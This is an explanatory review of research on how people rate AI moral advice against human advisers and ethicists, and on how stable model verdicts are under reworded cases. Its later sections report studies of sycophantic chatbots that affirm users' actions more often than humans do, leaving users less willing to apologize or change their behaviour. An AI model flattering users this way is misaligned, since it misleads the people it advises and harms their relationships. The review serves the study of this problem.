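# High human ratings of AI moral advice and the instability of its verdicts

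## How AI moral advice is rated and how its verdicts are tested

People ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, moral questions such as whether to report a colleague or who was wrong in an argument. Researchers study the answers in two main ways. Some ask people to rate the answers. Others give a model the same case in several wordings and check whether it reaches the same verdict each time.

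In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) found that people who did not know the source rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4 about as useful as advice from the New York Times's ethics columnist. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) retold everyday conflicts from a different point of view, and four models changed their verdicts in about a quarter of cases. These findings seem to conflict, but whether they do depends on what each kind of study measures.

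### From a prompt to an answer

The text that a user types is the prompt. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is complete. Early picks matter because the model computes everything that follows from text that includes them.

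Usually the program picks by sampling: it draws a token at random, with the probabilities as weights. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favors the likeliest tokens. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *l*, and the program divides the scores by the temperature *T* before it turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(l_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(l_j/T)}$$

A low temperature makes a model's verdicts consistent when one option is already much more likely than the other, but much less so when the two are close. Suppose that at the point where a model gives its verdict, "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.4, the setting in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, the odds in favor of "yes" rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 2.8 to 1, which is a probability of about 73%. Two runs of the same prompt would still disagree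 about 39% of the time. If "yes" had started at 0.95, they would disagree in about one pair in 800.

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token, as the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The open-source group LMSYS explains the main cause in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A server processes one user's prompt in a batch with other people's prompts, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so the order can change the total. A machine that kept only three digits would calculate 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 as 100 if it added from left to right, but as 101 if it added the two small numbers first. When two tokens are nearly tied, such a difference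 can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. Thinking Machines Lab wrote replacement routines that add the numbers the same way whatever the batch size, which removes this cause where a provider adopts them.

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice once therefore sees only one of a range of possible answers. Those answers may differ very little, but one answer isn't enough to tell how much they differ.

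### An invented case, and the parts of an answer

The following case is invented. A man promised a month ago to look after his sister's dog next weekend, while she and her husband go away for their anniversary. An old friend has now told him she will be in town only that weekend. The sister could still book a kennel for about $80, though the dog is miserable in kennels. The man explains all this to a chatbot and asks, "Should I tell my sister I can't do it?"

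Suppose the chatbot replies: "No. It's a hard spot to be in, and there's nothing wrong with wanting to see your friend. But your sister made her plans around your promise, and the dog would have a bad weekend. Could your friend come to you?"

The verdict is the answer's moral conclusion, here that he should not cancel. The reasons are the considerations it offers in support, here the sister's reliance on the promise and the dog. Everything else is manner, including the sympathetic second sentence, the length, the confidence of the tone and the friendly suggestion at the end. These parts can vary separately. The same verdict and reasons would fit into one curt line, and an equally kind reply could tell him to cancel.

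Differences in style can distort a comparison between a machine and a person. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 at first wrote much longer answers than the undergraduates it was being compared with. Length alone might have swayed the judges, so the researchers told the model to stay under 600 characters. Its answers were then closer in length but still longer, averaging 405 characters against the students' 324.

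The reply about the dog is free-text advice, meaning prose with no required label. To get a verdict from such a reply, someone has to read it and decide what it recommends, and some replies recommend nothing. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, researchers sorted replies into "yes", "no", "other" for answers that discuss the difficulty of the choice without making it, and refusals; 1,000 runs of one standard dilemma on GPT-4o produced all four. Many researchers instead use a forced choice, in which the model must pick from a fixed set of answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took their cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was in the wrong. In their main experiment, the model had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or else return no verdict. A forced choice makes answers easy to compare, but few people would use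 that format when they want advice.

### Rating one answer

In a rating study, researchers would show the man's message and the chatbot's reply to a group of people, who might score the reply from 1 to 7 for thoughtfulness and for trustworthiness. Another group might score a reply from a human adviser. Alternatively, each person might see both replies side by side and pick the better one. Both methods produce a one-shot rating, in which a person scores or compares single answers to a dilemma without seeing how the model responds to other wordings.

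Meincke and colleagues used both formats. They took twenty dilemmas from *The Ethicist*, a Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They chose columns published after GPT-4's release so that the model could not have learned Appiah's replies in training, and they gave it one sample of his writing so that differences in style would not determine the results. Some participants scored single pieces of advice for usefulness from 1 to 7. Others saw Appiah's advice next to the model's and chose the more useful. Neither group knew who or what had written the advice.

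Alan Turing proposed a precursor to studies like this one in 1950. He suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell them apart. Philosophers still disagree about what success in the game would mean. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *The Turing Test* lists three readings. The first is that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. The second is that success is evidence that the machine has the relevant features of a thinking brain. The third is that a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinker.

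In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and J. Zinser adapted Turing's imitation game to ethics. Their Moral Turing Test was meant to assess a machine's moral answers without an agreed answer key, which is hard to establish because people disagree about moral standards. An interrogator discusses only moral questions with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot identify it more often than chance.

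Because a machine might talk well about morality and still act badly, Allen and his co-authors also considered a version of the test in which the judge reads paired descriptions of what a human and a machine actually did, with identifying details removed. If the judge had to tell the two apart, a machine that consistently behaved better than people would be easy to spot and would fail because of its good behavior. In the comparative Moral Turing Test, the judge instead decides whether one of the two is less moral than the other, and the machine passes if judges rate it no lower than the human.

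Aharoni and colleagues showed a sample of American adults ten pairs of short passages, each explaining why some act, such as an armed robbery for drug money, was or was not wrong. In each pair, a student had written one passage and GPT-4 the other. Participants first compared the passages for quality, without any hint that a machine was involved, on questions such as which responder was more virtuous and which answer they agreed with more. They then learned that a chatbot had written half of the passages and tried to identify which ones. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, likewise asked 230 people both where an answer came from and whether they agreed with it.

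This version of the comparative test differs somewhat from the original because the judges compare two pieces of prose rather than the actions of a human and a machine. Aharoni and colleagues also deliberately left out conversation, to copy the brief, single encounter that a typical user has with a chatbot.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object to moral Turing tests in general because judging whether an act is right is a different ability from acting rightly. Someone can explain why it is good to help others and never help anyone. They think that giving the judge descriptions of actions does not solve this, because the judge still does not see the actions themselves. The objection is serious for a machine that will act by itself, but it has less force against a test of advice, because an adviser acts mostly through words. However, an adviser answers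 different people and hears the same problem described in different ways, and a single passage cannot show how it would respond to those differences.

### Asking again in other words

A rewording study sends the man's case to the model again with the same facts, but his message now ends, "Should I look after the dog as planned?" Suppose the model replies, "No. You're allowed plans of your own, and two nights in a kennel is a small cost. Tell your sister today so she has time to book."

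Both replies begin with "no", but in one the model tells him to keep his promise and in the other to break it. A researcher who compared only the first words would record agreement. Researchers need to compare stances instead. A stance is the position a verdict expresses toward an action, however the question is worded. "No" to "should I cancel?" and "yes" to "should I look after the dog?" express the same stance, and a consistent model would have given those two answers.

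The comparison is fair only if the second version is an equivalent rewording, one that keeps the morally relevant facts and the question the same. Reversing the question passes that test here, and telling the story about "a man" instead of "me" seems to pass it too. Adding "she let me down the last time I needed her" would fail, because a sensible adviser might well change their advice in response. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva draw a similar distinction among their own edits. They expected verdicts to stay the same when they changed a trivial detail or the narrator. When they added a remark, such as that the narrator's friends all approved, they allowed that a changed verdict might be a reasonable response to new information.

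Another language model wrote the altered versions, so two reviewers read 100 of them to check that it had followed its instructions. Both found the central conflict intact in every one, and 94% passed all the checks, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. Whether an altered version is equivalent to the original is still a matter of judgment, and someone defending a model's changed verdict can often start by arguing that the two versions differ.

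A reversal is a change of verdict between two equivalent versions of one case. This means a different label when the answers are forced-choice labels, and a different stance when the question is turned round, as in the dog case. The reversal rate is the share of case pairs that show a reversal.

Because a model's answers are sampled, its verdict may change even when the prompt stays the same. Researchers therefore need a noise floor, which is how often the verdict changes when they repeat exactly the same prompt. Suppose rewording the prompt changes the verdict in 20 of 100 cases. If repeating the original prompt also changes about 20, the rewording has had no effect beyond chance. If repetition changes only 5, the wording is the likely explanation for most of the 20. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran every unaltered case three times on each model and used the most common verdict as the reference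 point. For 200 of the cases, they drew fifteen answers each to see whether the verdicts concentrated on one label or spread over several.

### Reliability and validity

The measurement terms reliability and validity help distinguish these studies. Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is said to measure.

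A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is reliable, because someone who steps on it five times sees the same number each time. It is not a valid measure of that person's weight, because the number is always wrong. It would still work for tracking weight loss, so validity depends on what the reading is for. A scale that shows 68 kilos, then 74, then 71 is unreliable. Its average may be about right, but no single reading deserves much trust.

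Rewording studies test whether a model's verdicts are reliable, but not whether they are good. A model that told the man to cancel under every wording would get a perfect score, even if he plainly ought to keep his promise. Rating studies come closer to measuring quality, but they rely on readers' reactions. If fifty people closely agreed that the first reply deserves a 6, the rating would be reliable, but they might be responding to either the moral judgment or the kind second sentence. The rating also applies only to that reply, and how well it represents the model depends on how similar the model's other replies are.

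Raters can't check whether a model's verdicts are consistent. Raters in different groups could reasonably give a 6 to opposite advice, one to keeping the promise and the other to canceling, since both replies are considerate and offer a reason. Neither rater would learn that the same model had written both replies about the same man and dog.

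## Studies in which people rated AI advice against human advice

### Advice columnists and undergraduates

*ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to compare a chatbot's advice with a professional's. The researchers chose five letters at random from each of ten advice columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Ask a Manager* and Appiah's *The Ethicist*. They gave each letter to GPT-4 in a fresh chat, with no instruction except to respond, and kept the first reply. About 400 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each read one letter with the columnist's reply and GPT-4's, then said which was more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful, and which was better. The researchers told them only afterwards that a computer had written one of the two.

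Participants favored ChatGPT over the columnists on all five questions. Its replies were also about twice as long, averaging 281 words against 142, so the researchers repeated the survey with about 400 new participants and told the model each time to use fewer words than the columnist had. The average lengths were then almost equal, and participants again favored ChatGPT. The test statistics from this second survey imply that about 73% of participants thought its reply was better and about 69% thought it was more empathetic.

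The margin was wide, but few of the columnists were ethicists. Only five of the fifty letters came from *The Ethicist*, and most of the other columns deal with manners, family and work. Some of the letters dated from as early as 2019, so GPT-4's training data may have included the columnists' replies.

Aharoni and colleagues compared GPT-4's answers with students' answers in a way that favored the students. For each of ten acts, the researchers used only the best answer from 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, while GPT-4 had one try. A sample of 286 American adults, similar to the country in age, gender and ethnicity, compared each pair of answers on ten qualities and could also say that they had no preference.

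The researchers scored each quality by counting the pairs in which a participant favored GPT-4 and subtracting those in which the participant favored the student. The median participant favored GPT-4 by three pairs on intelligence, by two on rationality and agreement with the answer, and by one on trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. There was no significant difference on compassion. A lead of two pairs could mean agreeing with GPT-4 six times out of ten and with the student four times. The researchers call the overall effect large, but their statistic (an effect size *r* of 0.64) mostly reflects how consistently participants favored GPT-4 and depends much less on the size of the lead.

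GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative Moral Turing Test. It failed the original version because 80% of participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time once they knew that a computer had written one in each pair. Before they were told, only seven had suspected a machine. Aharoni and colleagues think participants may have recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality, which is the problem that Allen and his co-authors designed the comparative test to avoid. Participants mostly cited word choice and length.

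Participants in Howe and colleagues' surveys did no better than chance at the same task, with 54% correct in the first survey and 49% in the second. But each saw only one pair, while Aharoni and colleagues' participants read ten and could notice what the machine-written passages had in common.

The students' passages evaluated acts rather than giving advice. Five of the acts caused direct harm, such as punching a boy, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4's lead was larger for the harmful acts. The student's passage and GPT-4's presumably both condemned those acts, so participants were mostly choosing between two explanations of the same verdict.

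### Two comparisons with Kwame Anthony Appiah

In 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill and the Allen Institute for AI published work that compared a model with an ethicist. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two studies. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They found the model's explanations more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them more often, but the differences were small.

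In the second study, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from Appiah's column on fifty dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance. The raters did not know in advance that some of the advice came from an AI, although in both studies they often identified it when asked.

In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the psychologist Maximilian Maier, who studies bias in models' moral decisions, calls GPT-4o's advantage over Appiah slight and warns that it does not make the advice sounder. Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's training data partly overlaps in time with the columns that Dillion and colleagues used, so the data may include some of Appiah's answers.

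Meincke and colleagues' choice of columns ruled this out. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023), an early report on the same data, lists the twenty letters. In one, a woman has a friend who mistreats her nannies. In another, four friends have to share two Taylor Swift tickets. In a third, a man asks whether to tell his spouse, a hard-working doctor, about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. GPT-4 replied that keeping the secret was a breach of trust, though he might have wanted to be loved for himself, and that the doctor could have chosen to work less if he had told them. It praised his move toward honesty but did not explicitly tell him to confess.

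The researchers rewrote GPT-4's instructions many times until its replies matched Appiah's in length and layout. They did not base these changes on the content of the replies. For the comparison, they generated one reply to each letter. GPT-4's replies averaged 323 words and Appiah's 343.

Three panels judged the advice without knowing its source. One consisted of 100 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and another of MBA students at the Wharton School. For the third, the researchers invited four pastors, a rabbi and 13 academics, of whom 17 responded, and paid them $250 each. Within each panel, some people scored single replies and the others chose between two. Terwiesch and Meincke report these results:

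| Panel | Average score, Appiah | Average score, GPT-4 | Choices for GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Clergy and academics | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55.5%) |

The scores did not differ significantly in any panel. Across all three panels, participants chose GPT-4 57% of the time, significantly more than half. But when Meincke and colleagues analyzed the panels separately, only the online participants showed a significant preference.

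These two results are compatible, because choosing between two replies is a more sensitive test than scoring them separately. Individual scores varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and that variation can hide a small difference between the advisers. In a standard model of paired choices, a reply that seems better by *d* standard deviations on average wins with probability

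$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 57% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25. The 95% confidence interval from the scores, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.16 in Appiah's favor to 0.30 in GPT-4's. The scores can therefore rule out a large advantage for Appiah but not the small advantage for GPT-4 that the choices suggest.

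The expert panel is too small to support a firm conclusion. Eleven people made its 110 choices, and the confidence interval for the share favoring GPT-4 runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the experts may have had no preference or a substantial one in either direction. Terwiesch and Meincke also acknowledge that they found the experts mainly through their own networks. The AI's involvement was not fully hidden either, as some experts and students wrote to say they suspected that an AI had written some of the advice, though they found it hard to tell which.

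In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating quick judgments by online workers as more reliable than Appiah's own. He argues that a hurried reader may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. The timings support this worry. Online participants who compared replies took a median of 29 minutes to finish about ten letters and a short survey, which left less than three minutes to read each letter and two replies of more than 300 words each, and then choose. The experts took 39 minutes, not much longer. Ordinary readers of the column may read just as fast, so the results could still be a fair measure of how useful the advice seems to them.

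Terwiesch and Meincke note that averaging the ratings creates another difficulty. If half of readers give a piece of advice 7 and the other half give it 1, its average is 4, and it ranks below bland advice that everyone scores 5. Yet the first piece may be worth more to someone who needs a new way to see a problem and can easily ignore bad advice. Appiah's explanation of the result is related. Terwiesch told Wharton's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that Appiah attributes it to the AI's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" through its broad training.

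### When people know who wrote the advice

Meincke and colleagues' main study tested whether people still favor the AI's advice when they know where it comes from. They divided 642 people from Prolific into three groups and showed each person five of the same twenty letters. The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would rather have advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They picked the AI in 27.4% of cases. The second group saw both replies with their sources labeled and preferred the AI's in 46.8% of cases. The third saw both replies without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%. This is lower than the 60% from the smaller online panel in the pilot, which suggests the pilot somewhat overstated laypeople's preference.

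Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become more willing to take an AI's advice once they see how good it is. The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would like advice from, while the second said which reply was more useful to the letter writer. Someone could easily find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still prefer to ask a person. The researchers had registered a slightly different wording in advance, and they acknowledge that the change may account for part of the rise.

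In two surveys by Howe and colleagues, most participants judged ChatGPT's reply better than the human reply without knowing which was ChatGPT's. But when then asked who should answer a question of their own, 77% of participants in the first survey and 85% in the second chose a human over a computer.

The comparison between Meincke and colleagues' second and third groups does not have this problem. Both groups answered the same question about the same replies, so the labels explain the difference of about seven percentage points. The usefulness scores moved in the same direction. Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on the seven-point scale with labels, while GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher without them, which was not a significant difference. Because of a programming error, participants never saw the planned attention checks, but careless answers would more likely hide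 an effect of the labels than create one.

For four of the twenty letters, the AI did worse among people who had seen the labeled advice than among people who had seen only the letter. In these letters:

- a department chair at a college wondered about using ChatGPT for administrative work;
- a beachgoer asked about people who leave their things to reserve a spot and then go away;
- someone had doubts about paying to enter a historical site owned by the Sons of Confederate Veterans;
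- a father had recovered a stolen bike in intimidating circumstances and was unsure whether he had paid the right reward.

Meincke and colleagues noticed that these problems were less emotional than most of the others, and that Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4's replies were more abstract. If that explains the drop, people want an adviser to reach a verdict, at least on practical questions. But this explanation came after the results were known and is based on only four letters. The change of question also affects this comparison, but it probably made the AI look better in the second group, so it is unlikely to have caused the drop.

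*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), the journal version of their 2024 study, examined both the actual source of the answers and the source people believed they came from. Thirty people and two versions of GPT-3.5 answered sixty scenarios with a yes or no and a short justification. Another 153 people judged the answers and earned a five-cent bonus for each correct guess about the source. They guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one.

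Raters showed no overall preference for the human answers. In the most upsetting dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, they agreed more with the newer model than with the people. Across the whole study, however, they agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Suspecting an AI may make people disagree, but people might also assume that an answer they dislike came from a machine. Meincke and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that the source itself matters, because they chose at random who saw the labels.

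Professionals may also favor advice they believe a human wrote. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, a study of psychological rather than moral advice, licensed mental health clinicians compared GPT-4's advice with that of experts who answer letters in a Swedish national newspaper. Without knowing the source, they rated GPT-4's advice as comparable or better. They could not tell which replies came from GPT-4, but they gave higher marks for scientific quality and empathy to those they thought an expert had written.

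### Ratings of newer models

Far more capable models have since replaced GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. No one appears to have repeated the blind comparison with Appiah, or any other professional ethicist, using a model from 2026. Meincke and colleagues collected their data in 2023 and 2025, and told Knowledge at Wharton that they were curious whether the results would change now. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), a position paper from August, still cites Dillion and colleagues as recent evidence that people consider models comparable to expert ethicists.

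The closest study with somewhat newer models, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), compares them mainly with laypeople. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The first experiment used twelve short moral cases from earlier research. The models and 22 people recruited online had to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. The researchers kept the best human response to each case, and 590 other people then compared pairs of responses on each of these five tasks.

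Kilov and colleagues analyzed the choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor *i* a strength β and estimates the chance that *i* beats *j* as

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

The strength of the human responses was set at zero. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying relevant features, the highest score any model reached, which means it would beat the human response about 58% of the time. Only Meta's Llama 3.3 did significantly better than the people at reaching a clear moral conclusion, with an expected win rate of 55%. No model did significantly worse than the people on any task. The models' advantages were small, much like those in the comparisons with Appiah, even though the people in this study had no special training.

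In the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new cases that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details, and they added professional philosophers to the comparison. Several models lost their earlier advantage and were significantly worse than people at picking out the relevant facts. Kilov and colleagues argue that the usual test cases present only the facts that matter, which leaves models much less to sort out. The same may be true of letters to an advice column, since the writer has already decided what the problem is and which facts to mention. The man with the trust fund, for example, tells the columnist what he is hiding and what he is thinking of doing.

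Newer models do not always get higher ratings. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked teachers, fitness coaches, counselors and other people who give advice at work to judge replies to fifty posts on a Reddit forum about self-discipline. The judges did not know who had written the replies, and they ranked both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the reply that Reddit users had voted best. GPT-4o beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or affirm the user regardless of the merits, where GPT-5 did slightly better. The posts were about well-being, not ethics, but the result makes it risky to assume that a 2026 model would beat Appiah by more than GPT-4 did.

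People sometimes rate an AI adviser above human advisers even when they know it is an AI. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who discussed a charitable donation in a live chat rated GPT-5.5 well above human advisers, although the researchers had told them whether they would be talking to an AI or a human. The human advisers were other participants, so the result does not show how GPT-5.5 would compare with a professional.

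*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) compared recent models with professional philosophers using an automated judge instead of human raters. For each of 100 moral dilemmas, the models wrote a grading guide listing the points a good analysis should cover, and the judge checked it against a guide written by philosophers. The guides from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 88% and 89% of the philosophers' content, weighted by importance. When the same models were asked to analyze the dilemmas instead, they scored about 70% against the philosophers' guides.

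Zhu and Lazar see this as evidence that models recognize more moral considerations than they mention in an ordinary answer. However, four much smaller and weaker models scored between 81% and 86% on the list-writing task, so the task may be easy or the judge may be generous. Either way, covering the right considerations is different from giving advice that people would prefer to an ethicist's.

### Which ethicists, and which raters

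Almost all the raters in these studies were laypeople recruited online. Apart from the 17 clergy members and academics in Meincke and colleagues' pilot, no panel of ethics specialists judged a model's advice against an ethicist's. The claim that specialists find the two equally good rests on those 17 people, of whom six gave scores and 11 made choices.

The evidence about ethicists is even narrower, because Appiah wrote all the expert advice in both Dillion and colleagues' second study and Meincke and colleagues' work. More raters or letters would give a better estimate of how GPT-4 compares with him, but not of how it compares with ethicists in general, since another philosopher might be much more or much less useful to a person in difficulty. A broader comparison would require advice from several ethicists on the same problems.

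Terwiesch and Meincke stress that they studied Appiah's newspaper writing, not his ability to advise people. A columnist cannot question the letter writer before answering, and has to interest thousands of readers who do not share the problem. Someone who consulted Appiah in person might get better advice than he can print. A person can ask a chatbot follow-up questions or repeat the same question, but the studies by Howe, Aharoni, Meincke and their colleagues each used only one model answer per dilemma.

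## What raises a rating and what the advice does to people

A person who scores a single answer reacts to its verdict, reasons, tone and length at once. To learn which of these raised the score, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same. Most of the comparisons with students and columnists could not separate these effects, because GPT-4's answers differed from the human ones in several ways.

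### Wording and length

In November 2025, Warren, Nichols and colleagues challenged the result Aharoni and colleagues had obtained with the undergraduates' passages. Their paper, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's lead to the style of its language. As Liew, Tan and colleagues describe the argument in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), specialized vocabulary and sophisticated phrasing incline readers to see the machine as morally superior. Aharoni and Nahmias published a reply in the same journal.

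The ten pairs of passages alone cannot settle this dispute. GPT-4 may have written better sentences and also given better reasons, in which case the polished passages would score higher even if readers cared only about the reasons. A better test would rewrite the student's argument in GPT-4's style and GPT-4's argument in the student's, then have new readers score all four versions.

One experiment did something similar for a single aspect of style, friendliness. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine themselves in a quarrel and read a chatbot's reply about who was in the wrong. Some replies had a neutral, machine-like tone, and others made the same points in the tone of a close friend. In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that the friendly tone had a modest effect on how moral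 the chatbot seemed. Their coefficients imply a gain of about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the reply told readers they were in the wrong, and no gain when it took their side. The tone made no significant difference to what readers thought about the quarrel.

Other evidence about manner is only correlational. Liew and colleagues asked 758 people to imagine consulting a chatbot about several moral dilemmas. Those who found the chatbot more likeable and intelligent also thought it more capable of moral judgment. A likeable manner may make a chatbot seem more moral, but people who already thought well of chatbots might also have given high ratings on every question.

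Length probably does not explain GPT-4's success against the advice columnists, since readers still preferred its replies when Howe and colleagues kept them short. But the short replies were newly written, so their content may have changed too. None of these researchers measured the effect of length alone, which would require padding or trimming a reply without changing its content.

### Reasons

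Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, varied the reasons given in the advice while keeping its length roughly constant. In one of their dilemmas, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in Britain answered a dilemma like this one, chatted with an adviser called AdviceAI (actually GPT-4o), read its recommendation on the dilemma, and answered again.

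AdviceAI always recommended the self-interested option, in this case selling the laptop online. One group read plausible reasons for it, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. A second group read the recommendation without reasons, plus a neutral restatement of the facts to fill the space. A third read absurd reasons involving sentient laptops, alien observers and fortune-telling squirrels. Participants rated the adviser's quality and trustworthiness highest with the plausible reasons, lower with none and lowest with the absurd ones.

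This is experimental evidence that reasons raise a rating, but the raters weren't necessarily mistaken, because clear reasons may be part of what makes advice good. In the invented case of the man and his sister's dog, the chatbot's first reply mentions that the sister made her plans around his promise. He can check that reason, and if he knows she would happily book a kennel, he has grounds to set the advice aside. A bare "no" would give him nothing to check. Landes and colleagues add that someone who changes their mind because of a reason is using their own judgment and may understand the problem better afterwards.

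The objection about style is therefore strongest where the wording adds nothing to the reasons. Wording that makes a reason easier to understand is harder to classify, since it both improves the advice and makes it more attractive. A rater can also reward a reason that merely sounds good. The passage in favor of selling the laptop online includes the assurance that the uncle will "likely understand" the decision as a smart financial move, but the model had no information about the uncle, and the passage leaves out the promise to him.

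### Agreement with the reader

The verdict can change a rating far more than the presence of reasons does. In Landes and colleagues' first experiment, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of it in four-sentence passages, but some people saw only arguments for the altruistic option and others only arguments for the selfish one. On a 100-point scale, the altruistic advice scored 79 and the selfish advice 39.

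Readers may have thought the altruistic advice was morally better, or they may have liked advice that matched what they already believed. These explanations are hard to separate because most people lean toward the altruistic option. Before they saw any advice, participants in the third experiment averaged about 25 on a scale from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic).

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of agreement in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, though the participants did not know about that judgment. They then read a reply that either defended the person's behavior or criticized it. In the third, 800 people had an eight-round conversation about a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that either supported or opposed them.

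Participants preferred the supportive replies. The preprint gives figures for one of the two experiments with imagined conflicts and for the live conversations. In both, people rated the quality of the supportive replies 9% higher, and their stated likelihood of using the model again for similar questions was 13% higher. Measures of trust were 6% to 9% higher. Because the researchers assigned the replies at random, the agreement or disagreement caused these differences.

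It is less clear how much of the difference came from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism, since there was no neutral adviser. In the live conversations, the researchers told the supportive model to treat the participant's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the critical model to treat them as the opposite. They had asked for ambiguous conflicts, so the critical model must have condemned some people who had done little wrong, and those people had good reason to give it a low rating.

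In the comparisons with Appiah, participants judged replies to strangers' letters, so a reply could agree with the letter writer without agreeing with the participant. A reply that flattered the man with the secret trust fund might well annoy a reader who thought he should have told his spouse years ago. Cheng and colleagues' results are a better guide to how people rate advice about their own lives, and the researchers warn that training models to satisfy users may make the models more sycophantic.

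Participants who received supportive replies also judged themselves to be more in the right than those who received criticism, by 62% and 43% in the two experiments with imagined conflicts and by 25% in the live conversations. They were less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their own behavior, by 28% and 21% in the imagined conflicts and by 10% in the live conversations. Because there was no neutral adviser for comparison, part of these gaps may come from criticism making people more apologetic. The criticism at least matched what most Reddit users had thought about the imagined conflicts, but nobody knows who was right in the participants' own conflicts.

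People did not seem to recognize the flattery. In their written comments, they described the supportive model as objective, fair or unbiased about as often as the critical one. In an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the supportive model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's perspective. Participants who gave such replies high scores may not have noticed the omission.

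These effects were measured immediately, but a working paper suggests that some may last longer. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. In these experiments, sycophantic AI gave people emotional support immediately, and over time it changed how they approached their closest relationships.

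### Advice about a real donation

Cheng and colleagues also found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Maier and colleagues object that the human replies came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. To make a fairer comparison, they gave human advisers and GPT-5.5 similar instructions and had both give advice in live text chats.

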